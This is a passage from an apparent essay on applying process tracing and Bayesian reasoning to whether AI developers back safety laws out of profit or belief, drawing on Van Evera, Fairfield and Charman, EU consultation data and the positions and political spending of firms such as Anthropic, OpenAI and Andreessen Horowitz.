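An analyst who sees a request for particular terms in only one setting can also misread it. O'Mahoney describes a dispute over Medicare, the American health insurance program for the elderly, in which one scholar had concluded from a letter involving the National Association of Manufacturers that business wanted a version of the program. David Broockman then compared what business groups said in several settings, including before the Democrats' landslide in the 1964 election made some bill likely to pass. He found that they were completely opposed to Medicare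 and had backed an alternative to dilute the bill. A developer that proposes friendly amendments to an audit bill may be doing the same, so it helps to know what it said when the bill seemed unlikely to pass.

The table's predictions apply when interest works through deliberate calculation, and some of them change if the pathway is different. If Larkfield's leaders have talked themselves into a convenient fear, they will express it to every audience, just as people with a well-founded fear would. If managers mostly hired people who already favored audits, the company could keep supporting the bill long after the benefit had disappeared. The analyst therefore has to derive her predictions from the pathway she named when she stated the explanation.

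### Four tests

Van Evera judges a prediction by how certain and how unique it is. A prediction is certain if the explanation could hardly be true without it, and unique if no rival explanation predicts the same thing. Both are matters of degree. He combined them into four tests that political scientists now use in process tracing, which means using detailed evidence about a single event to work out what caused it.

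A *hoop test* uses a prediction that is certain but not unique. A murder suspect who was out of the state on the day of the murder is innocent, but being in the state doesn't make him guilty. If Larkfield's executives backed the audit bill to get rid of their rival, somebody at the company must have had some idea beforehand of what the audits would cost the rival. The explanation fails if nobody did, but it gains little support if somebody did, since a frightened company would probably also look into the bill's effects on the market.

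A *smoking-gun test* uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. Suppose the analyst finds a message from Larkfield's chief executive, sent before the decision, saying that the audits are useless for safety but will put the rival out of business. This message would be very hard to explain if fear had led Larkfield to support the bill. But few executives would write this down, so failing to find such a message hardly clears Larkfield.

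A *doubly decisive test* uses a prediction that is both certain and unique. Van Evera's example is a bank's security camera that records the robbers' faces. Suppose a legislative committee privately offers Larkfield a choice between two versions of the bill that are equally likely to pass. One requires thorough audits that would cost Larkfield more than it would gain from the rival's departure. The other requires superficial audits that are just expensive enough to close the rival down. A company that wants profit should choose the superficial audits, and a company that is afraid of large models should choose the thorough ones.

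A *straw-in-the-wind test* uses a prediction that is neither certain nor unique. Larkfield might have announced its support a week after reporting that it had lost customers to the rival. This timing would slightly favor the profit explanation, but it could easily be a coincidence, and the explanation could be true without it.

Van Evera says most of the predictions we work with are straws in the wind. Collier (2011) notes in *Understanding Process Tracing* that several of them can add up to important evidence, and that researchers can sometimes settle a question by combining tests when no single test is doubly decisive.

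The same fact can be a hoop test for one person and a straw in the wind for another. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a timid man is suspected of savagely murdering a horse trainer. If we assume that timid people never commit savage murders, he is innocent, but if we assume only that they rarely do, he is less likely to be guilty but still a suspect. Critics of AI companies often make the stronger kind of assumption when they say that anyone who really feared AI would stop building it. If the companies are even partly right that a less careful developer would then take the lead, their continuing to build counts against the belief-based account but doesn't eliminate it.

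People also disagree about how much it should count when the records don't mention something. Some historians think American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 in order to seize the Philippines. Others reject this because the leaders' diaries, private letters and official archives don't mention a plot. Van Evera says the believers reply that good conspirators leave no records. Both sides agree about what is in the archives but disagree about how likely a conspiracy was to leave a trace. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, from a British center for research on higher education, gives the everyday example of feeling in a pocket for change and finding none, which is strong evidence that there is none. Finding nothing about the rival would count for a good deal if investigators had read every message Larkfield's executives sent that year, but for very little if a journalist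 had seen only six leaked emails.

A test can be unfair as well as weak. Van Evera warns that a true explanation may fail a test when something else counteracts the cause. For instance, a frightened executive might say nothing in public because the company's lawyers had told her not to.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how much a finding counts. It is the probability of the finding if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. The next table gives the ratio for each of the four tests, with profit as the first explanation and fear as the rival. All the probabilities are assumptions. A ratio above 1 favors profit, and a ratio below 1 favors fear.

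| Test and finding | Probability if profit explains the support | Probability if fear explains it | Ratio if she finds it | Ratio if she finds it is not so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: somebody had an idea of the rival's costs | 0.99 | 0.8 | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| Smoking gun: the chief executive's message | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Doubly decisive: Larkfield chose superficial audits | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.05 |
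| Straw in the wind: support came just after it lost customers | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.88 |

Finding the message would multiply the odds that the motive was profit rather than fear by 100, even though the analyst had only a one in ten chance of finding it if the motive was profit. How much a finding counts depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under the other, even if it is unlikely under both.

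Fairfield and Charman (2015), in *Formal Bayesian Process Tracing*, think researchers could use only the ratios instead of the four tests. They criticize a published illustration of a smoking gun in which the two probabilities were 0.2 and 0.05, because the ratio is only 4. They suggest reserving "decisive" for ratios of about 1,000, and nothing in the table meets that standard. The tests' names are still a useful reminder that passing a test and failing it can have very different consequences.

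*The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science* (Fairfield and Charman, 2018) recommends judging these probabilities by imagining a world in which one explanation is true, ignoring that the finding is already known, and asking how surprising the finding would be. The analyst then does the same for the rival explanation. She has to describe the finding in detail, because small details can change the answer completely. In the paper's example, a researcher suspects that a government cut taxes to stimulate the economy, as the economist John Maynard Keynes advised, and looks for mentions of Keynes in the cabinet's records. A finance minister citing Keynes to justify the cut would support the suspicion, but a cabinet member's mention of Keynes that set off derisive jokes would not. Likewise, "the board discussed the rival" is too vague a finding to have a useful probability.

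### A worked example

Besides supporting the audit bill, Larkfield warns the public that its own models are dangerous, and it is about to sell shares. On the interest-based account, it warns people rather than staying quiet because it expects the warnings to attract investors. On the belief-based account, it does so because its leaders believe the warnings. The analyst has three findings:

- Larkfield issued warnings in the months before the share offering.
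- A private draft of its risk report describes the danger more mildly than its public statements do.
- It turned down a profitable contract on safety grounds, with no visible return.

She assumes these probabilities:

| Finding | Probability under interest | Probability under belief | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings before the share offering | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 |
| Private draft weaker than public statements | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
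| Sacrifice with no visible return | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Warnings before the offering are likely under either explanation, because frightened people would probably speak up in those months too. A mild draft is more likely if the company exaggerates in public, but a cautious employee could also have written it. The contract supports the belief explanation. It is a costly signal, an act that reveals what an actor is like because another kind of actor wouldn't find the sacrifice worthwhile. The analyst gives it a probability of only 0.5 under the belief explanation because frightened companies need money too.

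Bayes' rule tells her how to combine the findings. She starts with prior odds, which express how much more likely she thought one account was than the other before considering the findings, and multiplies them by each ratio:

new odds = prior odds × 1.29 × 2 × 0.4 = prior odds × 1.03

If she began with even odds, she now gives the interest-based account a probability of about 51%. If she began as a cynic, with odds of 3 to 1 in favor of interest, she ends at about 3.1 to 1. Together the three findings barely favor either account, although a newspaper could write a persuasive article from the share offering and the leaked draft alone, and a defender could write one from the contract alone.

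The first finding, warnings before the offering, favors interest over belief by only 1.29 to 1. Silence would have been more useful evidence, favoring belief by 3 to 1, because its probability is 0.1 under interest and 0.3 under belief.

Changing a single assumption can change the verdict:

| Changed assumption | Product of the ratios | Probability of interest, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 51% |
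| Mild draft under belief: 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 3.09 | 76% |
| Mild draft under belief: 0.6 instead of 0.3 | 0.51 | 34% |
| Sacrifice under interest: 0.05 instead of 0.2 | 0.26 | 20% |
| Sacrifice under interest: 0.5 instead of 0.2 | 2.57 | 72% |

If Larkfield's lawyers tone down every internal document, a mild draft is just as likely from a frightened company as from one acting out of interest, and belief becomes the more likely explanation. If companies like Larkfield often turn down contracts to impress other customers, the lost contract no longer favors belief, and interest becomes much more likely. So the analyst would do better to find out how the lawyers treat drafts than to collect more warnings.

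The percentages are rough estimates. Fairfield and Charman tried the method on a real case, Chile's removal of a regressive tax benefit in 2005, and had to revise their numbers several times to make them consistent. The analysis ran longer than Fairfield's original article, which had covered that case and three others. When the formal answer differed from an informal one, they found no way to tell whether it was better. The numbers are useful for finding where people disagree. For example, two people who argue about Larkfield's sincerity may find that they differ only on how lawyers edit drafts.

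### Counting related findings twice

Suppose Larkfield's press office issued twelve warnings before the offering, all resulting from one decision to run a campaign. Once we know about the first warning, the other eleven are nearly certain on either account, so each has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A critic who instead multiplies by 1.29 for every warning gets a product of about 20, and mistakes a finding that meant almost nothing for strong evidence of interest.

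The rule is to judge each finding in light of those already counted. So the 0.6 and 0.3 for the mild draft should be its probabilities given that Larkfield had issued the warnings. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an informant who tells a researcher a story that appeared in a newspaper months earlier. The informant may have read it there. They also note that close colleagues in a political party will tell similar stories, because they have shaped one another's views and probably have similar motives. So when ten Larkfield employees say that the company is sincere, a defender shouldn't count them as ten independent witnesses.

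A related finding can still count as evidence. If the critic finds a second mild draft that a different team wrote a year earlier, one cautious employee is less likely to be the reason for both. She can count the second draft, but she has to judge how surprising it would be under each explanation now that she knows about the first.

### Adding excuses without paying for them

The refused contract counts against the interest-based account. A commentator who favors that account may reply that Larkfield must have refused it to please a bigger customer. That explanation would make the sacrifice certain, so she replaces the 0.2 with 1. Without any new evidence, this change raises the product of the three ratios to 5.1 and the probability of the interest-based account from 51% to 84%.

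Her mistake is to forget how unlikely her story was before she needed it. Suppose that, on the interest-based account, there was a one in ten chance that such a customer existed and had this effect. She then has to multiply by 0.1, which leaves her story at odds of about 1 to 2 against the belief-based account. On these numbers, the possibility of a bigger customer already made up half of the original 0.2, so she counts it twice when she raises the figure to 1. If she finds letters from the customer, she can count them as a new finding. Defenders of Larkfield make the same mistake if they decide, without evidence, that an intern wrote the mild draft.

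Fairfield and Charman explain this penalty with a card trick. A stranger at a party shuffles a deck, and you draw the six of spades. If the deck was fair, the probability of that draw was 1 in 52. If the stranger is a magician whose deck forces people to draw the six of spades, the draw was certain. But before you drew, you had no reason to expect a magician to force the six of spades rather than any of the other 51 cards. The probability that the stranger is a magician is therefore split evenly among 52 possible tricks, which cancels the advantage this trick gets from making your draw certain.

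The penalty is smaller when the evidence rules out fewer versions of an explanation. The six of spades ruled out all but one of the 52 possible tricks. In Fairfield and Charman's other example, a hypothetical government expands its welfare programs because its approval rating has fallen below some critical level. That level could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 50%, and the actual rating was 44%. Only levels from 44% to 50% remain possible, because the rating hadn't fallen below the others. The penalty therefore multiplies the explanation's odds by about 7/25, compared with 1/52 for the magician. A commentator who says that developers start warning about AI when their market share falls "too low", without saying how low, should accept a similar penalty.

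Fairfield and Charman are right that when somebody thought of an explanation has no bearing on whether it is true. They distinguish an explanation that comes after the evidence from one that is arbitrary or needlessly complicated, and they oppose asking researchers to record predictions in advance. They argue that nobody can foresee all the evidence, and that a researcher with a list of predictions may look harder for evidence supporting the ones she likes. They rely on other scholars to notice when an author is too generous to a favorite explanation. But commentary on AI companies usually appears without that kind of review, and writing down a few predictions first takes little effort. TASO has a sensible rule for later changes: the bigger the change to an explanation, the more important it is to derive new implications from it and test them.

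### Treating the accounts as exclusive

The calculation for Larkfield allowed only two possibilities, but its leaders could be frightened and also want investors' money. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, says that mutually exclusive explanations are exceedingly rare in social science. When two motives can coexist, evidence of one isn't automatically evidence against the other.

Even when motives are mixed, an analyst can define explanations that exclude each other by specifying how much each motive mattered. Fairfield and Charman do this with Susan Stokes's research on Latin American presidents who promised to protect local industry and then opened up their economies. The presidents may have wanted to serve voters or to profit from the reforms. Fairfield and Charman suggest five explanations, ranging from "primarily" serving voters, through an equal mix, to "primarily" personal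 gain. They admit that words like "primarily" need more precise definitions.

For Larkfield, we could add a mixed account on which it would not have warned so loudly if either the hope of investment or the fear had been missing. Suppose again, purely as an assumption, that the three findings have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 on this account. Multiplying the probabilities for each account gives 0.144 for the mixture, 0.108 for interest and 0.105 for belief. If all three accounts started out equally likely, the mixture now has a probability of about 40%, and interest and belief, the two accounts the critic and the defender were arguing about, have about 30% each.

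Lumping all the rivals together as "not interest" can also mislead, because a finding can be likely under one rival and unlikely under another. Nina Tannenwald argued that a moral taboo has kept the United States from using nuclear weapons since 1945. Andrew Bennett gave this explanation a prior probability of 0.4. He gave the finding that officials had discussed moral limits a probability of 0.9 under the taboo and 0.7 under everything else, which raised the probability of the taboo to 0.46. Fairfield and Charman separated the rivals. They kept 0.7 for the explanation that leaders feared retaliation, since frightened leaders might prefer to sound principled. But they assigned 0.3 to the explanation that the weapons had no military use, because leaders who thought so would have less reason to pretend. The probability of the taboo then rose to 0.54, making it more likely than not. An analyst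 of Larkfield's warnings should likewise give legal duty, staff pressure and imitation their own probabilities if any of them is a serious possibility.

### Testing only the cases that prompted suspicion

People usually start asking about a company's motives when its position suits its business. Suppose eight developers each take a position on five safety bills, and profit influences none of these 40 positions. If each position is as likely to suit the developer's profit as not, about 20 will suit it by chance. A critic who writes only about those 20 will find that profit fits every case, while an admirer who writes only about the other 20 will find developers acting against their interests every time.

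Van Evera forbids choosing evidence this way and complains that older work in international relations often argued by example. An example can illustrate an explanation, but it tests the explanation only if it represents all the relevant cases or if the analyst studies it in enough detail to make it a proper case study. The critic can keep the case that first made her suspicious, as long as she also counts the cases that didn't. She could list every AI safety bill that reached a vote in California, New York and Massachusetts over three years, record how each large developer responded to each bill, even if it did nothing, and only then compare the positions with her estimates of profit.

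## Comparing developers, their critics and people with no stake

A list of how every large developer responded to every safety bill allows a new kind of test. If profit influences positions, developers who would lose money from a bill should oppose it more often than developers who wouldn't. Ideally, the developers would differ in no other way. Suppose Larkfield had a twin with the same models, researchers and fears, but the audit bill would close down Larkfield's rival and not the twin's. If Larkfield supported the bill and the twin didn't, profit would be almost the only explanation left.

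No two companies differ only in their stake in a safety law. Nvidia and Anthropic, for example, have different stakes, but they also employ different kinds of people with different experience. To isolate the effect of the stake, the analyst has to compare actors that are alike in other ways or measure the other differences and adjust for them statistically.

### Senators and coal

In 1977, after years of debate, Congress passed a law requiring coal companies to restore land they had strip-mined. Economists of the time mostly explained senators' votes on such laws by the interests of voters and industries in their states. In 1984 Joseph Kalt and Mark Zupan published a test of whether the senators' own ideology also mattered.

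They estimated what each state stood to gain or lose, using such things as its coal industry, its use of coal and the strength of its environmental groups. For ideology they used ratings from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that scores members of Congress on how they vote. In outline, their model was:

vote = a + b × (constituents' stake) + c × (senator's ideology) + error

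Here b is how much the vote changes with the stake when ideology stays the same, and c is how much it changes with ideology when the stake stays the same. If senators served only their constituents' interests, c would be about zero, but adding ideology made the model much better at predicting the votes.

But a senator from a state with many hikers may earn a high environmental rating just by doing what the hikers want. So Kalt and Zupan predicted each senator's rating from the characteristics of the state, and used the difference between the actual and predicted ratings as their measure of ideology. If a state's characteristics suggest a rating of 40 and its senator has a 70, her ideology score is 30. This procedure favors interest as an explanation, because it attributes to interest everything that interest and ideology have in common. The ideology score still helped to predict the votes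 on coal.

A leftover may contain whatever the researchers failed to measure. Goff and Grier (1993), in *On the (mis)measurement of legislator ideology and shirking*, argued that a state's average can't represent the particular voters a senator depends on. If half of a state's voters want no rules on strip mining (scored as 0) and half want the strictest rules (scored as 10), the average is 5. If miners elect one senator and environmentalists elect the other, the two will vote at 0 and 10. Both are 5 points from the average, so both look like ideologues, although each is serving her own supporters faithfully. Goff and Grier found that the more mixed a state's electorate was, the more its two senators' votes differed. They concluded that the existing evidence for ideology was equally consistent with senators being perfectly faithful to their supporters.

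The same worry applies to AI companies. If Anthropic supports a bill that it should oppose based on its costs, an admirer will attribute that support to belief. A critic can answer that Anthropic has customers or recruits who like safety laws, and that nobody measured their influence. The method can also understate belief. Founders who fear AI may choose a business that rewards caution, and a procedure like Kalt and Zupan's would then count some of their fear as interest.

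### Businesses and everyone else in Europe

The best comparison of different actors' views on AI rules comes from a consultation that the European Commission held between February and June 2020, a year before it proposed the EU's AI Act. The political scientists Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith analyzed the responses. They assumed that businesses mainly want profit and that other organizations mainly want something else, so they predicted that businesses would worry less about AI and prefer laxer rules.

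The Commission received 1,216 responses. The researchers dropped 460 that didn't identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. About 40% came from companies and business associations, and the rest from universities, campaign groups, trade unions, public authorities and others.

Respondents rated six worries about AI from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important), including danger to safety, discrimination and breaches of fundamental rights. They also rated the importance of six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight, record-keeping and clear liability rules. The researchers averaged each set of six ratings into a score. The table shows the scores their statistical model predicts for each type of respondent.

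| Respondent | Concern about AI | Preferred strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Campaign groups and other NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses scored lowest on both, as predicted, and the gaps in concern are unlikely to be due to chance. But even businesses rated the mandatory requirements above 4 out of 5. So if interest was responsible, it made businesses want somewhat less regulation but did not turn them against it altogether.

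The researchers also measured the strength of each country's commercial AI sector, using part of an index that covers such things as AI startups and their funding. For a business in a country at the bottom of the index, the model predicts a concern of about 4.1 and a strictness of about 4.4, compared with 3.8 and 4.1 at the top. The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with stronger sectors. An interest-based account predicts this, because businesses there have more to gain from permissive rules. The pattern also held when the researchers allowed for differences between countries in wealth, population, democracy and corruption.

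Interest should produce these differences, but other causes could too. Businesses wanted laxer rules and were also less worried. They may have talked themselves out of worrying, people who don't worry may prefer to work in business, or businesses may have known more about what AI could do. They were also writing to a future regulator, so they may have understated their fears. Comparing only businesses and campaign groups with the same level of concern, to remove the effect of belief, would hide part of the effect of interest if selling AI makes people less worried.

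Technology companies wanted rules about as strict as other businesses did, at 4.06 against 4.22, a difference too small to tell from zero. This fits a simple cost explanation poorly, because technology companies would have had to meet many of the requirements themselves and so should have wanted laxer rules than, say, retailers. Their concern was 0.4 points lower than that of other businesses, though this could be chance. The study included only about 50 technology companies, so it could have missed a real difference in how strict they wanted the rules to be. It also predates ChatGPT, and its questions were about discrimination and liability more than catastrophe. The study is good evidence that business interests are associated with laxer preferences, but we can't use it to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic disagree.

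### What businesses send to regulators

In some accounts of regulatory capture, companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by ten US federal agencies. They removed very short comments and mass mailings, which reduced the set from 13,698 to 2,664, and then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

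Businesses cited less than most other organizations. Comments from governments, campaign groups, trade associations and universities had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Businesses weren't unusually likely to cite themselves. Just 38 commenters made more than half of all self-citations: 13 civil society organizations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

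If AI companies were using public comments to overwhelm regulators with research, we would expect businesses to cite more research than other commenters do. They don't, so this version of the capture account fails a hoop test. The companies may instead supply their evidence in private meetings. They may also leave citing sources to trade associations, which often speak for businesses and cited legal sources at about three times the rate businesses did.

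Tran and colleagues go further and describe businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow the choices before a regulator, and civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen them. Their data can't support this because, as they acknowledge, they counted citations without recording what each comment asked for or how it used its sources. A campaign group could cite fifty papers that all support one ban. Academics also cite research by convention, whatever their motives.

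The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 could better see private influence. They included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. In 13 of the 17 interviews, experts named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, as an important channel. In ten they named influence over academics, for instance through funding, and in nine they named control over what information gets out. They mentioned flooding officials with information in only one interview, which agrees with what Tran and colleagues found in the comments.

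Several experts also doubted the theory that large developers want rules to keep out small ones. Only three interviews discussed using AI policy to affect competition. In one, an economist said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, since the cost already keeps newcomers out. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors would have to do it too. Most of the experts didn't think companies had captured American AI policy.

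Interviews like these are useful for finding pathways to investigate, but they are much weaker evidence that a pathway operated in a given case. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible pathways before asking which mattered, so the counts partly reflect what was in the table. Nobody working at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models took part. An expert who says that companies want to maximize profit may know this from meetings with them, or may be repeating a common assumption.

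### Who took which side

Four measures offer a more direct comparison. California's SB 1047 covered models by training cost, while the state's SB 53 covered developers mainly by revenue. New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to publish safety plans and disclose major incidents, and would have banned the release of high-risk models, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The fourth measure is federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on AI.

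The table gives positions up to the end of 2025. A dash means that the company took no widely reported position of its own.

| Actor | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Supported | Its policy chief criticized an early version, and the company welcomed the final one | Opposed |
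| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed | Welcomed the final version | Supported |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | — | Trade groups that represent it opposed | Supported, with light federal rules |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a step in the right direction once it had passed | Trade groups that represent it opposed | Supported |
| xAI | Its head, Elon Musk, endorsed it | — | — | — |
| Nvidia | — | — | — | Supported |
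| Andreessen Horowitz (venture capital) | Opposed | Critical | Opposed | Supported |

Most of these actors also spend money on politics. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million of federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each was a company record, although Nvidia's figure isn't strictly comparable because it used a different accounting method. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Adding the first-half figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives about $5.6 million for Anthropic and $3.8 million for OpenAI over nine months, compared with $6 million for Nvidia.

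These totals can't be used to test an explanation by interest, because lobbying disclosures list the bills a company discussed but not what it wanted done with them. Anthropic's disclosures mentioned export controls, children's online safety and electricity bills for data centers. OpenAI's included copyright and tests of its models' cybersecurity risks.

Election spending gives a better idea of the direction. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* identifies preemption as a key dispute between such groups.

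| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Main donors | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife ($25 million); Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($12.5 million each in 2025) | Anthropic (about half of $80 million) |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

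The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The donations come from HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, since it backed many candidates in safe seats. Meta pledged tens of millions of dollars to super PACs of its own. Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, but that spending covered far more than AI.

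Both networks spent heavily on Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. According to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $8.3 million against him, a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him, and he lost his primary by 35% to 39%. These two networks funded opposite sides, contrary to the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, that all the money is on the side of no regulation (quoted in Infobae).

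Brockman's gifts were personal, while Anthropic gave as a company, so Leading the Future's positions shouldn't be taken as OpenAI's. He backed out of giving another $25 million in September, as Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported.

### How well cost predicts the positions

If cost were all that mattered, a developer would oppose any bill that covers it, unless the bill burdened its rivals much more. The calculations from Kennard's model showed that such a large difference between frontier developers is unlikely. Cost alone therefore predicts that OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic would all have opposed SB 1047, and that large developers would at least have been unenthusiastic about SB 53. It also predicts that developers would favor preemption, because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty.

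OpenAI, Google and Meta mostly acted as we would expect if companies oppose rules that would cost them money. Meta's praise for SB 53 is a minor exception, since the legislature had already passed the bill and praise could no longer help it much. Meta also had a particular reason to dislike SB 1047. It published its models' weights, and the bill would have made it responsible for some of what other people did with them. The clear exceptions are Musk's position on SB 1047 and Anthropic's positions on SB 53 and preemption.

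This is a decent record for such a simple explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone who works out these predictions now already knows the positions. A company that sincerely thought state AI laws were badly designed would also have opposed SB 1047 and favored preemption. Seven actors and four measures are also too few to fit a model like Kalt and Zupan's, which covered a hundred senators.

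The cost of compliance also better explains why a developer's position changed from bill to bill. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and the state could have sued developers for some failures. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Anthropic and Meta were both friendlier to SB 53, which costs less to comply with. Fear of AI alone can't explain Anthropic's change, because the company was presumably no less afraid in 2024, when it would not fully endorse SB 1047. It may have thought the earlier bill's requirements were premature, as its policy chief, Jack Clark, often said about rules that go beyond transparency. That belief is about regulation rather than danger, and it is a convenient one for a developer.

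### Anthropic against OpenAI

The two most similar companies in the table took opposite sides on SB 53. In 2025 both sold access to closed models, earned far more than the law's $500 million threshold, depended on outside investors and already published safety frameworks much like those the law requires. The direct cost of compliance must have been nearly the same for both, so they should have taken the same side if cost were the whole explanation.

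A critic can look for an interest that only Anthropic had, and three are plausible. Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, which may pay more for a supplier with a cautious reputation, while OpenAI had hundreds of millions of consumers. Anthropic also recruited people worried about AI, who might have left if it had opposed a mild safety law. And it may have had less to lose in Washington, where Sacks already disliked it.

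These play the same role as the unmeasured voters in Goff and Grier's argument, and can be tested on other cases. If selling to businesses makes a developer want safety laws, then other developers that sell to businesses should want them too. The French developer Mistral sells to businesses, but two of Wei and colleagues' experts independently recalled that it lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements of the EU's AI Act. Aleph Alpha, a German company with business customers, also persuaded its government to resist the rules. The comparison is imperfect because both companies were much smaller than Anthropic, Mistral published the weights of many of its models, and the European law was stricter than SB 53. Still, it makes business customers a less convincing explanation on their own.

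The wish to keep worried employees is harder to dismiss. But Anthropic had so many of them because its founders, who left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety, attracted people who shared their view. The difference in belief came before Anthropic had any customers, revenue or reputation to protect. By 2025 the company may also have had a financial interest in acting on that belief, since opposing SB 53 would have embarrassed it more than it embarrassed OpenAI. Interest may therefore help explain why Anthropic stuck to its position, but that interest exists largely because of what its founders believed.

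Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 is informative for a similar reason. The bill would have covered xAI, which was spending heavily to catch up with its rivals. Musk had warned about AI for a decade, which is consistent with sincere belief. He was also suing OpenAI, which opposed the bill, so spite is possible. It is not very plausible that he hoped to profit by raising rivals' costs, because the bill would have burdened xAI about as much as OpenAI. A year later, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it and Meta refused to sign. xAI's choice is consistent with Musk caring about safety rules in particular, but also with the company wanting to avoid the code's rules on copyright and transparency.

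### The opponents of regulation

Anyone who suspects Anthropic of hidden motives has as much reason to be curious about Andreessen Horowitz. The firm invests in many startups, most of them too small for SB 53 to cover. In Kennard's model, exempt companies gain when a rule raises their larger competitors' costs. By that reasoning, the firm should have been indifferent to SB 53 or even pleased with it, but it criticized the bill.

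Other interests could explain this. Andreessen Horowitz also owned stakes in OpenAI and xAI, the startups it funds might one day grow past the threshold, and a mild law in California could encourage harsher ones elsewhere. Or the explanation may be ideology, since Andreessen has argued against regulating new technology for years, including in cases where he had little money at stake. A critic who concludes that Andreessen is a sincere libertarian because the simple cost calculation doesn't explain his position must accept the same reasoning for Anthropic. Anyone who says that Anthropic must have had some unmeasured interest in SB 53 must also look for one in Andreessen's case.

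Nvidia's support for preempting state AI laws fits its interest well, since rules that slow its customers reduce its sales. Leading the Future's affiliate urged Congress to adopt a White House framework that would override state laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*. The network said a patchwork of state laws would slow American progress and help China. Its donors would profit if Congress accepted this argument, but people who believed it and owned no AI shares would want preemption too. A good fit between position and profit is therefore no stronger evidence against opponents of regulation than against supporters.

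### People with less to gain

If the warnings came only from commercial interest, people without that interest shouldn't share them. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded. About 70% wanted AI safety research to get more priority. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply.

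The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts in 2024 and separated some answers by employer. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. We would expect a gap in this direction if self-interest influenced their answers. But 56% of all the experts worried more about government regulating AI too little than about it going too far, so the wish for more regulation isn't limited to developers who might profit from it.

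Both surveys are older than the models that prompted the warnings of 2026. More recent polls cover voters, who have no commercial stake but know much less about AI. In a CNBC poll reported by UA.News, 52% of registered voters thought companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32% thought companies should continue. Voters also have interests, such as jobs and electricity bills, so their opinion isn't a neutral standard either.

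Academics have interests too. Many depend on companies for funding or computing power, which is why so many of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried about industry's influence on universities. Others have built careers on studying AI's dangers and would lose grants if concern about those dangers faded. These interests push in different directions, so a view common in both groups probably doesn't depend on either interest alone.

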